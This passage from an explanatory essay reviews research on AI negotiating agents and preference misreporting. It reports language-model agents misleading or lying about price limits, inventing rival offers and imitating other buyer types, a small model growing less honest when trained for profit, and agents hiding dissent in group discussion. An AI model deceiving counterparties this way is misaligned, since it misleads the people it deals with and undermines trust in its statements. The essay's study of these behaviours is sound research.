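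These results are consistent with the idea that agents can limit extraction by giving their exact preferences to a party that has no stake in how the gains are split. They don't isolate that effect, because the mediator's instructions differed from the agents' as well as its information. Coarse disclosure is another way to limit extraction.

The ten models also ran at low reasoning effort. The researchers' confidence intervals account for differences between markets but not for variation in a model's answers to the same prompt, so a change as small as Sonnet 5's in the auctions could be due to chance.

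### Knowing what the other side wants without using it

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found much less extraction. The researchers had copies of an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, negotiate the purchase of a car. The buyer and seller had to settle ten terms: price, delivery date, down payment, trade-in value, model, colour, interior, warranty, service and accessories. Each agent's utility was a weighted sum over these terms, with weights drawn at random for each trial. The researchers scaled utility so that 0 was the agent's walk-away point and 1 was its ideal contract.

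Some agents received a list of the other side's preferences, sorted into critical, important and flexible. They were prompted to use the list to their own advantage, by demanding something in return for each concession and leaving the other side just enough that it would accept. Each condition had 100 trials.

| Who had the other side's list | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
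| neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Giving the list only to the seller helped the buyer. The seller's own utility fell slightly, though that could be due to chance.

The buyer's benefit is uncertain. The small standard errors imply that the averages leave out failed negotiations, which were more common when only the seller had the list. If a failed negotiation counts as 0, the buyer averages about 0.56 whether or not the seller has the list, while the seller's average falls from 0.39 to 0.31 when it has the list. There is no sign that the list helped the seller, whether or not failed negotiations are counted.

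The agents generally understood what the other side wanted. Another language model read their written reasoning and extracted their beliefs about the other side's priorities. A buyer's belief counted as correct if it identified one of the seller's five most important preferences and its direction. By the middle of a negotiation, more than 70% of the beliefs held by buyers with the list were correct. This test was easy for them because the answers were in their prompt. But even agents without the list did better than chance, so they were learning something from the conversation.

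The agents had trouble when they made offers. Sellers tended to move towards what they thought the buyer wanted, while buyers tended to withhold what they thought the seller wanted. An agent trading one thing for another should gain on its own priorities in the same offer as it makes a concession. Cosentino and colleagues found that agents making concessions gained little or nothing on average, and often lost. When only one side had the list, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions.

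Final car prices differed by less than $1,000 on average between deals in which the seller gave way on the model or interior and deals in which the buyer did, even though a seller that gives up its preferred model should be able to ask for a higher price. When the two sides disagreed on such terms, the buyer got its way in 63% to 91% of cases. The first price mentioned was a far better predictor of the final price than how much either side cared about price.

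The researchers then tried to fix this with a template that required both agents to write down, before each offer, something to concede, something to demand in return and the resulting package. When both sides had lists, the template brought their deals no closer to the point where neither could gain without the other losing. Failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%, but this may mean little, because the failure rate also varied between the two experiments when the conditions were the same. With no lists and no template, negotiations failed in 13% of trials in one experiment and 5% in the other.

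In one exchange, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller then offered to add accessories in return for cutting the allowance back to $5,000. Both offers were reasonable trades, but they made no progress because the seller's offer undid what the buyer had asked for instead of building on it.

A replication with another open-weight model, DeepSeek-R1, gave similar results. Giving the list only to the seller raised the buyer's utility by 0.070, almost exactly as before, and lowered the seller's by 0.016. Slightly fewer negotiations failed than when neither side had a list, so here the buyer still benefits if failures count as 0. The template again brought no clear improvement. The main difference was that DeepSeek-R1's buyers also moved towards what they thought the seller wanted.

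### Why one study found extraction and the other accommodation

The two studies agree more about finding value than about capturing it. When both car negotiators had lists, their deals were closer to efficient and their combined utility rose from 1.096 to 1.148. The studies disagree about whether agents exploit what they learn, and several differences between the experiments could explain this.

| | Erdogan and colleagues | Cosentino and colleagues |
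|---|---|---|
| Models | ten, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 | Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 |
| Fullest disclosure | exact values | priorities in three tiers |
| Who received it | usually both sides | neither, one or both |
| Main outcome measure | combined gains, or how evenly the agents split them | each side's own utility |
| Instructions about agreement | no reward for agreeing or for being fair | making a deal is important |

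The most obvious explanation is that the car study used much older AI models. The form of disclosure also matters. A seller that knows a luxury interior is "critical" to the buyer still doesn't know how much extra the buyer would pay for it. The trading agents knew such figures exactly and were instructed to calculate both sides' gains from each serious option. The car negotiators were given even their own preferences in tiers, and were urged to converge on a deal as the conversation went on.

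A third study suggests that even newer models given exact price limits do not necessarily use them to extract a better deal. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), agents bargained over cheap groceries such as rice and bananas. One side, both sides or neither knew the other's exact price limit. The study tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. In theory, the better-informed side should take most of the gain. But with all five models, the side that did not know the other's limit took more, between 58% and 70% of the gain.

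Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the uninformed side started with an ambitious offer and the informed side moved towards it. The informed agents often misled the other side about their own limits, so they were not being generous, but misleading the other side didn't get them better prices.

The bargaining procedure may explain much of the difference. In the grocery study, both agents made offers simultaneously for up to six rounds and traded at the midpoint once their offers met or crossed, so neither could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. When both agents knew each other's limits, they split the gain almost evenly. The most lopsided bargains in the ten-model study came when one agent knew the other's exact limit and could make the last offer. An agent in that position only has to name a price just inside the limit, whereas a car negotiator has to coordinate ten terms over many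 turns. This explanation is tentative because no experiment has yet varied the procedure, the instructions and the form of disclosure separately.

Training can also teach a model to exploit a disclosed limit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximize its profit as a buyer that knew the seller's limit. Prices moved in the model's favour by about 45% of the gap between the buyer's and seller's limits, and the model became less honest. A company that trains its own negotiating agents for profit could unintentionally get the same result.

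### What a disclosed limit can cost

How much an agent loses by revealing its limit depends on how well the other side uses that information. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) measured the loss against an opponent that used it perfectly, a fixed program that negotiated refunds, bills and private sales. If an agent's message stated its limit, the program offered exactly that amount and did not change its offer.

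A simple rule-based agent that kept its limit secret obtained 70% of the best achievable gain on average. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit and changed nothing else, the gain fell to zero. In the same test with two small language models, forced disclosure lowered the agent's gain by about 30% of the best achievable gain, counting only cases where the agent reached a deal with or without the disclosure and had not already revealed its limit.

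Liu describes the program as harsher than today's language models, which often fail to exploit a limit they know. The cowboy's agent may have been lucky with its opponent when it announced its $100 budget. Many agents would take the same risk. The 17 open-weight models Liu tested stated their limits in 2% to 80% of negotiations, and all but one revealed the limit more often than they agreed to a deal that broke it.

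### True information from a trusted source

In both the ten-model study and the car study, the experimenters gave agents the other side's true preferences. The agents had no reason to doubt this information, so neither study tests whether an agent should trust what another announces. The trading agents could also describe their own preferences in conversation, but their instructions warned that such statements were unverified.

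The results might have been quite different if the agents had relied on announcements instead. In the example with X and Y, agent B lost most of its gain because A knew that B valued X at 95 and Y at 5. If B had announced values of 55 for X and 45 for Y, and A had believed it, A would have expected B to refuse the extractive counteroffer.

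## Announcing false preferences for advantage

If agent B had announced those false values for X and Y, it would have been *misreporting*, which means announcing false preferences to gain from how others respond. Agents also announce false preferences under social pressure, but the agents considered here do so to get a better price or a larger share.

### Trading at the midpoint

Suppose a buyer values an item at 10 and supplying it costs the seller 4. Each announces a figure without seeing the other's. If the buyer's figure is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint.

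| Buyer announces | Seller announces | Price | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 8 | no trade | 0 | 0 |

Either side gains by misreporting if the other is honest. When both misreport this much, they lose the whole surplus of 6. A buyer who knew that the seller would announce 8 could announce 8 too and still gain 2, but the buyer has to guess.

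Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, worked out how far each side should misreport in this game. In the standard example, the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c are each equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, restate the equilibrium:

- the buyer announces 2v/3 + 1/12
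- the seller announces 2c/3 + 1/4.

A buyer with a value of 0.9 therefore announces about 0.68. If it announced 0.9, it would trade 97.5% of the time at an average price of 0.74, for an average gain of 0.158. By announcing 0.68, it trades only 65% of the time, but the average price falls to 0.575 and its average gain rises to 0.211.

Under these rules, the two trade only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4. They miss 44% of the trades that would have benefited both. The missed trades are the least valuable, so the traders still realise 27/32, or about 84%, of the possible gains.

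Agents on one side would still gain by misreporting if the other side were honest. If every buyer announced its true value, a seller would do best to exaggerate more, by announcing 2c/3 + 1/3.

The game has many other equilibria. *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) shows that some realise as much of the gains as the one above, while others realise none. For example, if all sellers announce 1 and all buyers announce 0, nobody trades and nobody can gain by changing only their own announcement. But in eight experiments reported in *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, participants captured a large part of the gains, and their behaviour broadly resembled the equilibrium with the two formulas above.

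Traders misreport less when they face more competition. Satterthwaite and Williams (1989) show in *The Rate of Convergence to Efficiency in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction* that, in a market with m buyers and m sellers, the gap between a trader's bid and true value shrinks at least in proportion to 1/m. In a large market, one trader's announcement rarely affects the price, so a trader who misreports gains little and risks losing a good trade.

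### Why changing the rules does not remove the loss

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that some worthwhile trades will fail under any rules, not just splitting the difference, if three conditions hold: the ranges of possible values and costs overlap, and every figure in each range is possible; traders are free to refuse if they expect to lose; and nobody outside the trade subsidises it.

Their proof starts from the *revelation principle*. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a mediator could ask both sides for their true figures, work out what each would have done in that equilibrium, and carry out the result. Neither side would gain by lying to the mediator, because a lie would only change the strategy played on its behalf, and no other strategy does better in equilibrium. So it is enough to study procedures in which honesty is each side's best choice.

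Such a procedure has to leave a buyer with at least as much as it could get by pretending to have a lower value. For all worthwhile trades to happen in the example with figures from 0 to 1, the buyer must gain at least 1/6 on average, and so must the seller, for the same reason. The trades produce an average gain of only 1/6 in total, so an outsider would have to contribute another 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite also show that no unsubsidised procedure can achieve more than the 84% in this example.

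The result does not apply when the buyer's value is always above the seller's cost, because a fixed price between the two ranges works every time. In the grocery experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, for example, a seller's cost for a kilogram of rice was between $1.20 and $2.10, and a buyer's limit was between $2.10 and $3.00, so a price of $2.10 would have suited every pair. The agents reached a deal in at least 97.5% of trials, but they did not have to solve the problem that the theorem describes. Lecture notes from Ohio State University give another exception. If each person starts out owning half of the item, a simple procedure can achieve both honesty and efficiency, because neither person knows yet whether they will buy or sell.

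### Imitating another agent's preferences

An agent can also mislead others through its choices. In a *Stackelberg game*, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower observes it and responds. A leader that doesn't know the follower's preferences may try several strategies and infer the preferences from the responses. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) considers a follower that anticipates this and responds as if it had different preferences.

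In one example, a ranger can patrol one of two conservation areas and a poacher attacks one. A type A poacher gains 3 from a successful attack on area 1 but only 1/3 from a successful attack on area 2. A type B poacher gains 1 from either. Both types lose 1 if caught. The ranger gains about 1 by catching the poacher and loses 1 otherwise.

The ranger does best against type A by patrolling area 1 three quarters of the time, which gives the poacher an average gain of 0 and the ranger 1/2. The ranger does best against type B by dividing its time equally, which gives it an average gain of 0. If a type-A poacher always responds as type B would, the ranger divides its time equally and the poacher attacks area 1. The poacher's average gain then rises from 0 to 1, while the ranger's falls from 1/2 to 0.

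The ranger can prevent this with little loss. When it seems to face type B, it can patrol area 1 very slightly more than half the time, so that a real type-B poacher attacks area 2. A type-A poacher pretending to be type B must then attack area 2 as well, and loses 1/3 on average. (Gan and colleagues give the result as −1, but their own payoffs give −1/3.) It therefore does better to behave honestly. If the two types are equally common, this policy gives the ranger an average of 0.2475, compared with 0.25 if poachers never pretended and 0 if the ranger ignored the possibility that they might.

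Such defences can be hard to find. Gan and colleagues prove that computing the leader's best policy is intractable in general, as is computing one guaranteed to come reasonably close.

The follower's problem is easier. In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) let the follower invent any preferences instead of choosing from a known list of types. They prove that the follower can always compute optimal or arbitrarily near-optimal false preferences in time that grows only moderately with the size of the game.

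One of their examples can be applied to a booking site that decides how often to charge a fee. For a traveller's agent, using the site is worth 1 without the fee and 0 with it, while using a rival site is worth 0.1. The site gains only if it charges the fee and the agent stays. It should charge 90% of the time, which makes staying worth 0.1, just enough to keep the agent. But if the agent consistently behaves as though the rival were worth 0.99, the site can charge only 1% of the time. The agent then gets 0.99 instead of 0.1, and the site's average gain falls from 0.9 to 0.01.

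To be convincing, the agent must act on its false preferences while the site is learning, which may mean leaving for the rival when it would rather stay. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) includes this disadvantage in its model, in which a regulator offers people incentives to choose a sustainable option and estimates each person's profile from their choices. Someone who imitates another profile may get better incentives later, but has to make choices that are worse for them in the meantime.

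Imitation can sometimes help the leader too. In Gan and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, a follower that pretends to value mutual cooperation persuades the leader to cooperate. If the follower then cooperates as well, even though it would prefer to defect, each player loses 1 instead of 2.

### Misreporting to one's own agent

People can also lie to the software that acts for them. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies people who enter their preferences into learning agents, as advertisers do on some platforms. The agents then play the same game against each other many times, and each learns to do about as well, on average, as the best single fixed action would have done.

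A user may gain by giving their agent false preferences, even though the agent tries to maximize whatever the user tells it to. The agent's actions affect what the other agents learn to do, and a user who foresees this may be able to use it to their advantage.

In one example, two firms make the same product at a cost of 0.5 per unit, and the market price is 1 minus their total output. Each firm tells its agent its cost, and the agent learns how much to produce.

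| Cost firm 1 reports | Cost firm 2 reports | Outputs | Price | Firm 1's true profit | Firm 2's true profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.167 and 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

If firm 1 claims a cost of 0.375, its agent produces more than is profitable at the current price. The other agent responds by producing less, which more than makes up for the loss. The last row shows the equilibrium when both firms choose their reports strategically. Both earn less than if both had reported honestly, although their customers pay less.

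Kolumbus and Nisan prove that, in two-firm markets of this kind, honest reporting by both firms is an equilibrium only if both have zero costs or if honesty would leave one firm producing nothing. How misreporting affects profits depends on the game. In another of their examples, both users end up better off after misreporting. In a family of games resembling matching pennies, each user can often gain by misreporting alone, but when both misreport optimally, they get the same payoffs as if both had been honest.

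The usual advice about auctions can also reverse when people bid through learning agents. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so people bidding for themselves do best to bid their true value. Kolumbus and Nisan report from related work that people using learning agents can gain by misreporting their values to the agents in these auctions, but do better to report truthfully in first-price auctions, where winners pay their own bids.

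These lies would be hard for other agents to detect. Firm 1 lies to its own agent about its preferences, and the agent then honestly pursues the preferences it was given. Anyone who inspected the agent's instructions or reasoning would find no deception.

### Misstating priorities while seeming fair

When people negotiate over several things, they can lie about which ones matter most to them. In *The Misrepresentation Game*, Gratch, Nazari and Johnson (2016) looked for lies that leave the other side feeling fairly treated.

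In one example, a man and a woman divide three apples and three oranges. He values every piece of fruit at $5. She values each apple at $10 and each orange at nothing. If both are honest, a fair division gives her two apples and him the rest, which is worth $20 to each of them. If she claims to like all fruit equally, he thinks there is $30 to divide, so he sees three apples for her and three oranges for him as an even split. That split is actually worth $15 to him and $30 to her.

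Gratch and colleagues call this the *fixed-pie lie*. The liar claims to have the same priorities as the other person, who is likely to believe it because negotiators tend to assume their interests are opposed. An impostor could rise in Isabella's reliability order in the same way.

The fixed-pie lie is the best possible lie if the liar knows the other side's ranking, the other side is honest, and all the issues can be divided in the same number of ways. The researchers checked all 14,400 combinations of two people's rankings of five issues and found none in which lying did worse than honesty. Lying is riskier when the liar has to learn the other side's ranking through conversation. If it claims to love apples and then learns that the other person dislikes them, it has to take the apples or admit the lie. In simulations of this situation, honesty sometimes did better, depending on how many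 questions the agent asked.

The researchers then asked 75 people, recruited online, to imagine dividing fruit with someone. All read a short dialogue and received the same offer, but the other person's statements about priorities differed.

| What the other person said | Accepted the offer | Fairness of the offer (1 to 5) | Trust in the other person (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| falsely claimed the same priorities | 88% | 3.73 | 3.15 |
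| stated its true priorities | 58% | 2.81 | 3.04 |
| asked questions but revealed nothing | 56% | 3.04 | 3.19 |

The differences in acceptance and fairness between the liar and the other two are unlikely to be due to chance. Honesty did badly because it revealed that the other person was keeping most of the benefit. The liar was not trusted significantly more or less than the others, so its advantage came from making the offer look fair. The study was small and hypothetical, and participants couldn't question the other person.

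In a real negotiation, they could have tested the claim by proposing the reverse. If the woman liked all fruit equally, she would be just as happy with the three oranges.

### What language-model agents misstate

Miceli-Barone and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read their grocery negotiations and rate how honest agents were about their own price limits. A score of 0 meant lying outright, 1 making misleading but technically true statements, 2 withholding information without lying, and 4 being helpful even against one's own interest. Agents that knew both limits averaged between 1.01 and 1.26 with all five models, so they usually misled rather than lied. Some agents lied, though, such as a Claude Opus 4.7 seller that claimed a minimum price about $1 above its real one in a negotiation where neither side knew the other's limit.

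Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest average honesty score, 1.11, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B each scored about 1.36. This comparison can't show whether lying helps a model get more of the surplus, because each model bargained only with copies of itself. What one copy gained the other lost, so every model averaged about half the surplus. GPT-5.2 also judged all the transcripts, including its own.

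*PieArena* (2026) pitted different models against each other and found an association between lying and success. In 3,270 negotiations that ended in a mutually beneficial deal, an agent that told one more lie per message than its opponent got 3.2 percentage points more of the gain on average. Agents with better reputations than their opponents tended to get less. For typical differences in lying or reputation, each association amounts to just under two percentage points. Neither result proves that lying causes success, and the sample excludes failed negotiations, where lies might have done the most harm.

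Models also pretend to be a different type, though less than they could. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), high-type language-model buyers tended to want larger orders than low-type buyers, and could gain by passing for the low type. The researchers classified the aim behind each turn and found that, on average, high-type buyers were imitating the low type in 13.8% of turns, while low-type buyers were imitating the high type in 1.3%. But among buyers that moved first, high types asked for an average of 78 units and low types for 42, so their opening offers largely revealed their type.

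Some models invent competing offers, which resembles the booking agent's pretence about a rival site. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found invented offers most often with o4-mini, an older OpenAI model.

When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained their small model for profit as a seller instead of a buyer, its honesty score fell by up to 0.72. With one training method, the average price exceeded the buyer's limit, so buyers traded at a loss. A model they trained to play both roles against itself reached fewer deals than before and lost up to 14% of the available gains when one side knew more than the other. Its messages stayed bland while its offers became more extreme, like a buyer announcing 6 to a seller announcing 8.

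### How misreporting affects honest agents

A listener that expects misreporting will correct for it, even when a particular speaker is honest. Suppose a hotel knows that travellers' limits are equally likely to be anything up to 200 euros, and that travellers make offers according to Chatterjee and Samuelson's formula. A traveller with a limit of 200 then offers 150, so a hotel that hears 150 infers a limit of 200. It will infer the same about an honest traveller whose limit is 150, and if they keep bargaining, it may hold out for 170 and lose the booking.

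An offer in this game is informative because a traveller who offers too little may lose the room. A remark such as "I can't go above 150" carries no such risk, and if every traveller would make it, the hotel should ignore it even when it is true.

Language models don't discount such claims consistently. In the grocery study, the judge also scored how much agents believed unverifiable claims, where 2 meant they evaluated the claims critically and 3 meant they tended to trust them. The averages ranged from 1.44 to 2.05 when neither side knew the other's limit, and from 2.25 to 2.69 for agents whose opponent knew their limit, although those opponents were misleading them. Yet the more trusting side usually got the better price, so believing the claims did not stop it from bargaining hard.

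If only some travellers misreport, this also hurts the honest ones. Suppose half of travellers offer their true limit and half follow the formula. A hotel that hears 150 should put the chance that the traveller is honest at 40% and estimate the limit at 180. That is 30 euros too high for an honest traveller and 20 too low for one who is misreporting. This gives honest travellers a reason to understate their limits too, and each one who does moves the hotel's estimate closer to 200.

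## How groups come to follow announced rather than private preferences

A traveller might understate her price limit to get a cheaper room, but people also misstate their preferences just to avoid disapproval or an argument. The economist Timur Kuran named this *preference falsification* in 1987 and wrote a book about it, *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). If enough members of a group do it, the group may choose something few of them want.

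The management expert Jerry Harvey gave a well-known example. His family was at home in Texas on a hot afternoon when his father-in-law suggested driving more than 50 miles to Abilene for dinner. Everyone agreed, and the trip was miserable. Afterwards, all four admitted they would rather have stayed home. Three had agreed because the others seemed keen, and the father-in-law had suggested the trip only because he thought the others were bored. Harvey called this kind of outcome the *Abilene paradox*.

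Harvey's family misjudged what the others wanted. *An Influence Network Model to Study Discrepancies in Expressed and Private Opinions* (Ye, Qin and colleagues, 2018) describes *pluralistic ignorance* as when people privately reject a view but believe that most others accept it. Preference falsification doesn't require that mistaken belief. The staff of a company may all know that nobody likes the director's plan, and still praise it because the director is listening. An anonymous survey would have kept Harvey's family at home, but the staff would learn nothing new from one.

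Disagreement can stay hidden even in groups whose task is to deliberate. Ye and colleagues cite a finding that more than a third of jurors in criminal trials would privately have voted against their jury's decision.

### Why such agreement can collapse suddenly

Agreement that depends on preference falsification can look stable until just before it collapses. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, argues that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide their dislike while the opposition seems weak. A slight increase in the opposition's apparent size can then bring down a government that seemed unshakeable.

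Suppose all ten residents of a building want to replace its manager, but most will say so only after enough others have. One resident needs nobody else to go first. Two residents need two others to go first, and the remaining seven need three, four, and so on up to nine. The first resident complains and nobody joins in. Then one of the two who needed two others loses patience and decides one is enough. Her complaint makes two, which is enough for the next resident, whose complaint makes three, and so on until all ten have complained. The manager's apparent support falls from 90% to zero, although all ten wanted a replacement from the start.

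Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) applies this distinction between private and public preferences to the East European revolutions of 1989. By hiding their dislike of their governments, people misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising. Kuran also argues that such a revolution looks inevitable in hindsight because it exposes conflicts that people had been hiding.

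The theory is better at explaining why a collapse surprises people than at predicting one. An observer who knew that all ten residents disliked the manager would still need to know how many others each was waiting for. It may also matter who those others are. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012) mentions the idea that people respond more to those in their own social networks than to strangers in a distant city. It also criticizes popular accounts of the Arab Spring for leaving out important parts of the original theories.

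### A false announcement among the flatmates

Preference falsification also distorts trust when agents judge one another's reliability by their announced preferences. Ghosh and Sano treated the announcements as honest in the case of the three flatmates and the Monet print. Suppose instead that Ken privately prefers the left wall but says "right", because he thinks Isabella badly wants the right wall and he doesn't want a quarrel. John prefers the left wall too, so two of the three privately want the print on the left.

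The others hear the same announcements as in the original case, so the result is the same. Isabella comes to rely on Ken as much as on herself, John adopts her preference, and they hang the picture on the right wall.

| | Ken honestly says "left" | Ken falsely says "right" |
|---|---|---|
| Result of an immediate vote | left wall, 2 to 1 | right wall, 2 to 1 |
| Whom Isabella relies on most after the reliability update | herself | herself and Ken |
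| Ken's place in her order | last | joint first |
| What they announce after revising | Isabella and John right, Ken left | all three right |

If the flatmates vote immediately, Ken's lie decides the result. If they revise their preferences first, the right wall wins either way, because John defers to Isabella whatever Ken says. In that case, the lie makes the group falsely appear unanimous. If Ken had been honest, the others would have known that he disagreed and could have offered him something in return.

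John's final preference is less clear. If he has really revised it, only Ken is disappointed. But if he has changed only what he announces, as Velázquez-Quesada's alternative reading allows, two of the three still privately prefer the left wall.

Ken gained influence without trying to. His lie put him at the top of Isabella's reliability order, when honesty would have put him at the bottom. Because her rule rewards agreement between announcements, it also rewards false agreement. Agents who know this have another reason to hide what they want.

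### A model of withheld dissent

*Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models what happens over many rounds of discussion when some agents hide their disagreement. The model is meant to explain why some studies find that groups of language models do better by discussing a question than by voting on it, while others find no benefit. The agents in the model judge which of two possible answers is correct.

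Each agent has a private belief and makes a public statement. In every round it sees the latest statements of several others and then acts as follows:

1. If most of those statements match its belief, it states its belief.
2. If most of them contradict its belief, it *withholds* its dissent with probability c, which means that it states the majority's answer instead. In that case it also *internalizes* the majority's answer, adopting it as its own belief, with probability a.
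3. Whenever it states its own belief, it may also reconsider. The probability of this is ρ times the share of visible statements that disagree with it. An agent that reconsiders settles on the correct answer with probability r.

The *net correction rate*, γ, is ρ(2r − 1). It measures how much more often open disagreement leads agents to the correct answer than away from it.

To see when a group can recover from a mistake, suppose that almost everyone in a very large group believes the wrong answer and only 100 agents believe the right one, so each of the 100 sees only wrong answers. Let a = 0.5, ρ = 1 and r = 0.8, which makes γ = 0.6.

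| | c = 0.5 | c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct agents who withhold | 50 | 60 |
| – of whom adopt the wrong answer | 25 | 30 |
| Correct agents who speak up | 50 | 40 |
| – of whom reconsider and go wrong | 10 | 8 |
| Other agents they win over | 40 | 32 |
| Correct agents afterwards | 105 | 94 |

The number won over doesn't depend on how many statements each agent sees. If every agent sees five, each dissenter has about five listeners, but makes up only a fifth of what each of them hears. (The table ignores a delay of one round before a statement affects its listeners.)

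In general, withholding costs the correct minority a fraction ca of its members per round, while speaking up gains it a fraction (1 − c)γ. The two are equal at the critical withholding rate

c* = γ / (γ + a).

With these numbers, c* is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. A small correct minority grows and can overturn the consensus if agents withhold less often than that, but dies out if they withhold more often.

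Withholding does lasting damage here only because agents internalize what they say. If a is 0, c* is 1, so a group can recover as long as its agents sometimes speak up. If a is 1, c* falls to about 0.38. If reconsidering is no better than guessing (r = 0.5), c* is 0, so the correct minority can never grow.

The formula assumes that each agent sees effectively a random sample of at least three others, and that agents reconsider more when they see more dissent. It also describes the worst starting point, where almost everyone is wrong. Above the threshold, a group can still reach the right answer if enough of its members start with it. When γ is positive, a group that already agrees on the right answer keeps it however often its agents withhold, because there is no dissent to hide.

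### Tests on language models

Mansuri and colleagues tested the model with simulated hiring panels. Five copies of the same language model had to choose the stronger of two candidates, meaning the one with more positive findings. A shared briefing contained three findings in favour of the weaker candidate and one in favour of the stronger. Each agent also had private notes. Most agents' notes left the weaker candidate ahead by four findings to three, while "informed" agents saw the stronger one ahead by five to four. The combined notes always favoured the stronger candidate. Psychologists have used such *hidden profile* tasks with people since the 1980s.

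There were 120 tasks, each with zero to three informed agents. The agents first answered independently. In each of three rounds that followed, every agent published a recommendation and could reveal one of its notes, but it couldn't argue its case in words. The researchers also asked each agent separately for its *private answer*, telling it that nobody on the panel would see the reply. They use this answer as a measurement and do not claim that it shows what a model believes.

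The experiment used nine models, mostly small or inexpensive ones. GPT-4o mini and Mixtral 8x22B answer without reasoning first. The other seven, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, reason by default. Each team was given one of three prompts. In the first, agents were told to answer honestly and that a lone correct dissenter was worth more to the team than agreement. The second contained only the task. In the third, agents were told that the team valued agreement, that contradicting the group in public was costly, and that they should defer to the emerging consensus unless certain it was wrong.

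Agents withheld more as the instructions put more pressure on them to conform. Teams gained less from discussion, measured as accuracy after the last round minus accuracy before the first, when their withholding rate was further above their own threshold. The reasoning models withheld less than the other two but were above their thresholds under all three instructions. Their thresholds were low because their private answers tended to move to the majority's side along with their public ones, which gave them a high internalization rate.

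The researchers then switched reasoning off in five of these models and reduced it to the minimum in Gemini 3.8 Flash. With all six, the net correction rate and the benefit of discussion rose, while internalization fell or stayed the same. Withholding did not change consistently. A larger benefit from discussion does not necessarily mean a better final answer, because the benefit also depends on how well the team did beforehand.

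The reasoning models also tended to share notes that supported their own choice and withhold those that pointed to the right one. Teams of GPT-4o mini more often shared enough evidence to determine the right choice, though they made less use of it. These teams gained more from discussion even though GPT-4o mini is the weaker model.

Three other sets of tasks gave mixed support. The benefit again fell as withholding rose above the threshold on HiddenBench, another hidden profile test, and on MedEInst, where one finding can change a medical diagnosis. MuSiQue, which requires agents to combine facts from several documents, showed no clear relationship between withholding and the benefit. The net correction rate there was always negative, so the model predicted no recovery, but discussion still helped. One reason is that agents wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list, so the wrong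 answers were scattered and none attracted a large majority.

Withholding was least common on HiddenBench, where each private clue rules out one option and so gives the agent a clear reason to object. It was most common on MedEInst, where most private clues are neutral and even the crucial one is weak compared with the shared case description.

To test whether withholding causes the loss, Mansuri and colleagues recorded their predictions and then set c themselves in runs with four models. In one condition, software replaced each agent's public answer with the majority answer it had just seen, which sets c to 1. The benefit of discussion almost disappeared. The setup partly guarantees this result, because the team's score depends on its public answers, and a team forced to repeat its majority answer has little chance to overturn it. In the other condition, the software published the agents'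 private answers, which sets c to 0. This increased the benefit only for GPT-4o mini, so the evidence that more openness improves discussion comes from one old model. The other three models' public and private answers already matched, so publishing the private answers revealed little dissent.

The study's measure of withholding also includes some honest changes of mind. It counts any case where an agent privately disagreed with the majority in one round and publicly agreed with it in the next, even if a newly revealed note had persuaded the agent. In most of the rounds counted as withholding for the reasoning models, the agent's private answer matched the majority's and the visible evidence supported it. The private answer and the visible evidence differed mainly with GPT-4o mini and under the instruction to value agreement. Much of what looks like conformity in the reasoning models may therefore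 be ordinary persuasion, though on these tasks it often led them to the wrong answer.

The correction rate, γ, has a similar weakness. When the researchers shuffled the amounts of dissent among the agents, they found only a minority of settings in which reconsidering had risen in proportion to dissent. They therefore treat γ as a description of how beliefs changed, not as the effect of hearing disagreement. The model also predicted too few recoveries. Teams that started with a wrong majority often recovered when a private note was revealed, but the model doesn't account for evidence.

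### Groups with no correct answer

Agents can withhold and internalize preferences as well as judgements. But a net correction rate makes sense only if agents who reconsider tend to reach a better view. When a group is choosing between a sea view and a quiet room, hearing dissent does not steer everyone towards one option. Setting r to 0.5 to reflect this makes γ and c* zero, so a preference that hardly anyone holds can't spread through discussion, which seems reasonable. The harder case is a preference that almost everyone holds and almost nobody admits to, as in Harvey's family.

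Mansuri and colleagues' rule for public statements can describe such a group without assuming a correct answer. Suppose that everyone in a large group privately wants to stay at home, and that this never changes, but all begin by saying "go". In each round, everyone sees three statements and, if at least two are "go", says "go" too with probability c.

| Withholding rate c | Share who eventually say "stay" |
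|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6% |
| 0.90 | 17% |
| 0.88 | 100% |

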